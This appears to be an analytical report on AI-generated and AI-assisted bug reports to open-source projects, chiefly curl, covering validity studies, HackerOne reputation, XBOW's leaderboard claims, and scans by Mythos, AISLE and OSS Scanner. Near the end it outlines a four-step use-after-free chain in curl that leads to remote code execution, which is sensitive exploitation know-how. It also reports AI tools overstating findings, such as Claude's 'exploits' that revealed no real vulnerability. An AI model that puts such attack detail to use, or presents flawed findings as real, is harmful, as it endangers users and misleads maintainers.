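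One language model read each report and its discussion, looking for signs of AI involvement and for the maintainers' verdict. A second model repeated the work, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. The models flagged 3,000 reports (2.5%) as involving AI. The share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026, while the total number of bug reports stayed fairly stable. Public bug trackers apparently did not receive a surge of reports like the one sent to the security inboxes at curl, CPython and Log4j.

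Liu and colleagues separated reports of bugs that AI found first from reports of bugs that a person ran into and then used AI to investigate or write up. They put reports that maintainers suspected were AI-generated in a separate group.

| Role of AI | Reports | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid among decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI found the bug | 396 | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
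| AI helped a person | 2,508 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Suspected by maintainers | 96 | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| None known | 117,918 | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

Overall, 61% of decided AI-involved reports were valid, against 51% of the others, but the two groups came from different projects and periods. Python projects supplied almost half of the AI-involved reports and only a quarter of the rest. When Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and three-month period, the share of valid reports was 0.37 percentage points lower for the AI-involved ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

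Where AI had found the bug, the share of all reports confirmed as valid was about 11 points lower after the same adjustment. Most of those reports were neither confirmed nor rejected. Fewer than one in five got any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. The 68% in the table therefore applies only to the minority of reports that received a clear verdict.

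Among AI-involved reports with a clear verdict, the share judged valid rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter. This is the same direction of change that Kroah-Hartman described, but the estimate comes from a straight-line fit, so it can't show whether the change happened overnight. The share of reports without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026.

The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when it had helped to diagnose it. Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference, which is further reason not to judge a report by its prose. AI-generated code or instructions for triggering a bug still needed checking. Maintainers rejected 24% of them, compared with 5% of the rest, although the 24% is only 8 of 34 cases.

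The researchers also submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs until something breaks. Before submitting, they reran every test on the latest version and had colleagues check for misuse of the software. By the time of writing, maintainers had accepted 37 reports and rejected two, and most of the other 14 were undecided. Fuzzing produces a crash, so these bugs are easier to demonstrate than ones suspected from reading code. Even so, the results suggest that much of the quality of an AI-assisted report depends on checking it before submission.

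### What the detection misses

The models could label a report as AI-involved only if the reporter admitted using AI or the thread contained other evidence of it. Curl's reporters soon stopped admitting it, and Stenberg came to think that nearly all of them used AI, so 11% in September looks low even for ordinary bugs. Any undetected AI reports went into the "none known" group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Reporters who disclose their methods may also be more careful than those who don't.

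The study excluded private security reports and counted any real bug as "valid", whether or not it affected security. Its 61% is therefore better compared with the 58% of curl's 2026 reports that identified something wrong than with the 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities. The comparison is still loose, because the 61% excludes undecided reports and curl's figure does not.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 294 projects with over two million pull requests (proposed code changes) and issues (bug reports and other requests). They used data from before 2025 to estimate how each measure would have developed, then compared the estimates with what happened. This method avoided the detection problem because it didn't require them to identify AI use. Pull requests increased, and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. Among one-time contributors,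 the acceptance rate was 18% below the estimate.

This captures undisclosed AI use, but also everything else that changed in 2025. An influx of beginners who didn't use AI would produce a similar result, and so would maintainers becoming stricter because they were tired of slop.

Afroz and colleagues also analysed how developers talk about AI contributions, using 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 threads from a mailing list for open-source mentors. The developers described a flood of plausible but poor work from people who never came back, and some had begun blocking newcomers. However, the researchers found the blog posts and Reddit threads by searching for phrases such as "low-quality contributions", which would have missed a maintainer who had quietly merged a good AI-written fix. The discussions are therefore weak evidence of how many projects face this burden, though they are good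 evidence of what it is like.

The same is true of Larson, Karwasz and Torvalds, who wrote because something had gone wrong. But their accounts include details that the large samples lack, such as how long a report took to refute and whether ten reports described the same bug. They also cover private security inboxes, which neither study sampled.

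## AI tools tested on curl, and what bounty activity says about hacking skill

Curl's experience suggests an argument against a common way of judging how well AI can hack:

1. People cite activity on bug bounties, such as the number of reports or a place on a leaderboard, as a sign of AI hacking ability.
2. Maintainers found that much AI-assisted activity consisted of reports about flaws that did not exist.
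3. So bounty activity alone does not show hacking ability.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers. Part of their evidence was that the company XBOW had topped HackerOne's US leaderboard after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. They also cited a US government contest and Google's bug-finding AI.

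The rest of the argument is harder to find. The LessWrong post *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities*, by a computer scientist, comes close. It lists the AI slop sent to curl as a reason for pessimism about whether AI could find vulnerabilities in real software, but treats this only as a hint and goes on to test a model. The full argument is best read as an inference from curl's record, and Stenberg's own claims are narrower. When he said in May 2025 that no valid AI-assisted report had arrived, he was describing reports sent to curl, and he had been expecting better tools since 2024.

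Curl's record supports the third step, but not the stronger conclusion that AI can't hack, because the slop came from people who used chatbots badly. There is also a gap between the first two steps, since the slop at curl was counted when it was submitted, while a leaderboard mostly counts accepted reports.

### How HackerOne awards reputation

According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points. The user gains 7 points when a programme accepts a report and none when it closes the report as informative. The user loses 5 points for a report closed as not applicable and 10 for one closed as spam. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average.

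A reporter can therefore be wrong more often than right and still gain points. Seven accepted reports at 7 points each and nine inapplicable ones at −5 each give a net gain of 4 points. The WebSocket reporter could thus have had a decent reputation despite filing many bad reports. Volume can also outweigh importance, since nine accepted reports without a bounty earn 63 points, while one accepted report with the largest bonus earns 57.

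HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* explains two published averages that correct for volume. Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and measures how often someone is right. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and measures severity. XBOW's announcement was about its rank, which depends on total reputation.

### XBOW's rise in 2025

XBOW's product is an AI penetration tester, which attacks running websites from outside as a hired human tester would. In June 2025 the company announced that it had reached first place in the US. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gave outcomes for nearly 1,060 submissions. The published figures add up to 1,044:

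| Outcome | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged (accepted but not yet resolved) | 303 | 29% |
| New or pending | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

The same post claimed that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. That is wrong by XBOW's own count, since 245 reports were classed as informative or not applicable. Still, XBOW was not sending the kind of slop that curl received. Programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with an outcome (49%), and many of the duplicates were presumably real flaws that someone else had reported first.

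XBOW's severity figures cover more than its accepted reports. XBOW wrote that programme owners had classified its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That makes 885 reports, more than twice as many as programmes had accepted in total, so the figures must include some that were duplicates, rejected or still undecided.

XBOW avoided slop by checking its findings. Many of them involved cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. To test one, XBOW opened the page in an automated browser and checked whether the code ran. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on the system, said he had given "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" about vulnerabilities. XBOW's security staff also reviewed every report before submission, because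 HackerOne required it.

HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* The article gives XBOW a score of around 17, apparently on the 50-point Impact scale. Casey Ellis, founder of a platform that competes with HackerOne, said such tools find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, denied that XBOW's finds were basic, but said the bounties did not cover the cost of running it.

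*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher with a company in the same field, puts XBOW's bounty earnings at less than $40,000 since February 2024. According to a colleague of the author, about 90% of XBOW's leaderboard score came from cross-site scripting. The post also says most of the programmes that received XBOW's reports paid no bounties, so there was less competition for their bugs.

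HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains that HackerOne began listing individuals separately from AI-powered groups in August 2025. XBOW reached first place worldwide for the second quarter and then stopped pursuing the ranking. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had proved AI could match human security research. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* reports that by early 2026 much the same freelancers led the rankings as before. Many used AI, but the author's impression was that they still did most of the hard work themselves. XBOW has since offered much better evidence of skill than a leaderboard position, announcing that in six days it built a complete attack on Google's Chrome browser that ended in control of a Windows machine.

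XBOW's rank on HackerOne showed that its reports were often right, but not that it could do what the best human hackers do. A programme can accept a report that was easy to produce, describes a minor flaw, or depended heavily on the person who checked it. The fabricated reports sent to curl don't directly discredit anyone's high rank, however, because HackerOne rewards accepted reports and deducts points for bad ones.

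### The Rogers list and Mythos

Curl offers better evidence than a leaderboard, because its maintainers have judged whole batches of findings from AI tools that they could name.

In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's maintainers a long list of possible faults he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser, and several other tools. Most were small bugs, but Stenberg was delighted and had soon merged 22 fixes. Rogers later joined AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis. According to *Daniel's week* for 25 September 2026, only three people had written more changes to curl that year.

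By May 2026 Stenberg credited ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security with two to three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The tools had also led to probably a dozen or more CVEs. That period includes the last months of the bounty, when the share of reports that were confirmed was at its lowest. Some people were finding real faults in curl with AI while others used it to make up false ones, so counting only the bounty reports would have underestimated what AI could do.

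Mythos, an Anthropic model, received much more publicity. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg was promised access, but after weeks of delay he agreed to let someone else run the scan and send him the results. The report, which arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

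The curl team spent some hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the other was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty non-security bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found better or more advanced flaws than the AI tools curl had already used. But in the same post he wrote that AI analysers in general were "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. They can detect when code contradicts a comment or a protocol specification, and they can check code for platforms where curl can't run its other analysers.

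However, one scan of curl is a poor test of a model. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs written in C, and earlier AI tools had already helped remove many of the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledged. He also said Mythos might do better on other code. Readers of his post wondered whether the person who ran the scan had used the model thoroughly. Stenberg didn't know how much computing the scan had used. When someone suggested testing Mythos on an older version of curl, he left that to others.

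The scan also appears to have missed some vulnerabilities. It reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are flaws where a program misuses its own memory. On 24 June curl released fixes for three such flaws that AISLE had found, which AISLE (2026) lists among its six CVEs in that release. Curl's previous release was in April, so the flaws were almost certainly in the code that Mythos had scanned. Mythos could have missed them because of the model itself or because of how someone ran it.

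Another search in June gave a similar result to the Mythos scan. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg wrote that the team confirmed one as a vulnerability and that the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms.

### AISLE after the empty lists, August 2026

On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could not find any more flaws in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system. The next day, before his team had finished reviewing AISLE's 29 reports, Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0" and "Aisle: 29". *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of the 29 became low-severity CVEs in curl 8.22.0.

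Fort, who works for AISLE and received the credit for all six, called the result "six to zero". He is right that AISLE could not have chosen a flattering baseline afterwards, because Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its search. Curl's maintainers, not AISLE, decided which findings counted.

But the zeros meant that Mythos and Codex Security had nothing left to report, because curl had already dealt with what they found earlier. AISLE had also searched curl before, but says it made important improvements to its product in late summer. A fairer comparison would run every tool on one old version of curl, with the same budget.

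Stenberg's later account supports AISLE's broader claim to be good at finding vulnerabilities. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual has found. AISLE's figures add up to the same total: 5 from autumn 2025, 6 in June, 6 in the August search and 18 in the October release. About 30 of these date from 2026, which is over a third of the 81 confirmed vulnerabilities Stenberg had counted for that year by mid-November.

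He also described AISLE's findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Fort calls the system autonomous, and it may well search without help. But the 35 CVEs are the combined work of AISLE's staff and software, so they don't measure what the software can do alone. XBOW's rank has the same problem.

### OSS Scanner's 45 findings, November 2026

Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg explained that curl's maintainers signed up for regular scans after Anthropic used the tool to find a high-severity flaw in curl in September. On 5 November they received an automated email reporting 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low, along with 23 ordinary bugs.

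The team judged all 45. It confirmed five as vulnerabilities, including the one reported as medium severity, which it downgraded to low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. In the last case, the existing code was correct, and the proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

The table compares these verdicts with Stenberg's figures for ordinary vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

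| Verdict | OSS Scanner | Ordinary reports in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 5 of 45 (11%) | about 15% |
| Just a bug | 36 of 45 (80%) | about 43% |
| Any real fault | 41 of 45 (91%) | about 58% |
| No real fault | 4 of 45 (9%) | about 42% |

OSS Scanner had a slightly lower confirmed rate than the people reporting to curl, but a far larger share of its reports identified a real fault. That share, 91%, is also the firmer result, because it stays the same whether curl classes a finding as a vulnerability or just a bug. The 11% confirmed rate would have been 16% with two more confirmations, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

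The confirmed rate also depends on what a tool's owner calls a vulnerability. In September AISLE sent curl 160 further findings labelled as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg agreed that most were genuine. If AISLE had called them all vulnerabilities and added them to its 18 CVEs from the October release, its confirmed rate would have been 18 out of 178, or 10%, for the same discoveries. Mythos, with one out of five confirmed, would then have had twice AISLE's rate despite finding far less.

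An attacker would care most about the number and severity of curl's vulnerabilities, and five low-severity ones are a modest result. The scan gave the maintainers 41 faults to fix, eleven of which were still open on 18 November. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He noted that users had never run into many of these problems, and was prepared to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

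### Finding, judging and exploiting a flaw

AI tools are now clearly good at finding faults in curl but much worse at judging whether a fault matters, a weakness they share with human reporters. Only four of OSS Scanner's 45 severity labels were upheld on review.

Testing a finding doesn't always show whether it is a real vulnerability. In the trial described in *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote two working exploits for htmltree, a small Perl program, but neither revealed a vulnerability. The first worked when Claude ran it, but it depended on changing a setting that tells Perl where to look for code, and anyone who controls that setting can already make Perl programs run code of their choice. Claude produced the second after being told to try harder. It relied on an option that Claude treated as a security check, although the manual describes it as a simple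 test of the file type.

Exploiting a real flaw takes more work still, and curl's best example is the one that Anthropic reported on 15 September 2026. Luna Tong, a researcher there, found it with OSS Scanner. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains how a malicious server could use it to run code on a victim's machine:

1. The victim uploads a file to the server over HTTP/2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
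2. Curl abandons the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it. The application then frees that memory for other uses.
3. As libcurl shuts down, it sends the server a request that leaks memory addresses from the victim's machine. It then stores the server's answer in the memory that the application freed.
4. The answer replaces the address of a function that curl is about to call, so curl runs the attacker's code instead.

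Tong's report came with a ready-made environment for reproducing the attack, unlike the fabricated HTTP/3 report of May 2025. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, and Stenberg called the report "awesome".

He still thought that a real attack would probably just crash curl. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with, and memory layout varies between systems and applications, so the team rated the flaw high instead of critical. Even so, the attack is much stronger evidence of hacking skill than the low-severity findings, though it is not clear whose skill it shows. Stenberg wrote only that the discovery "presumably" involved Anthropic's AI models, and he did not say how much of the exploit Tong had built herself.
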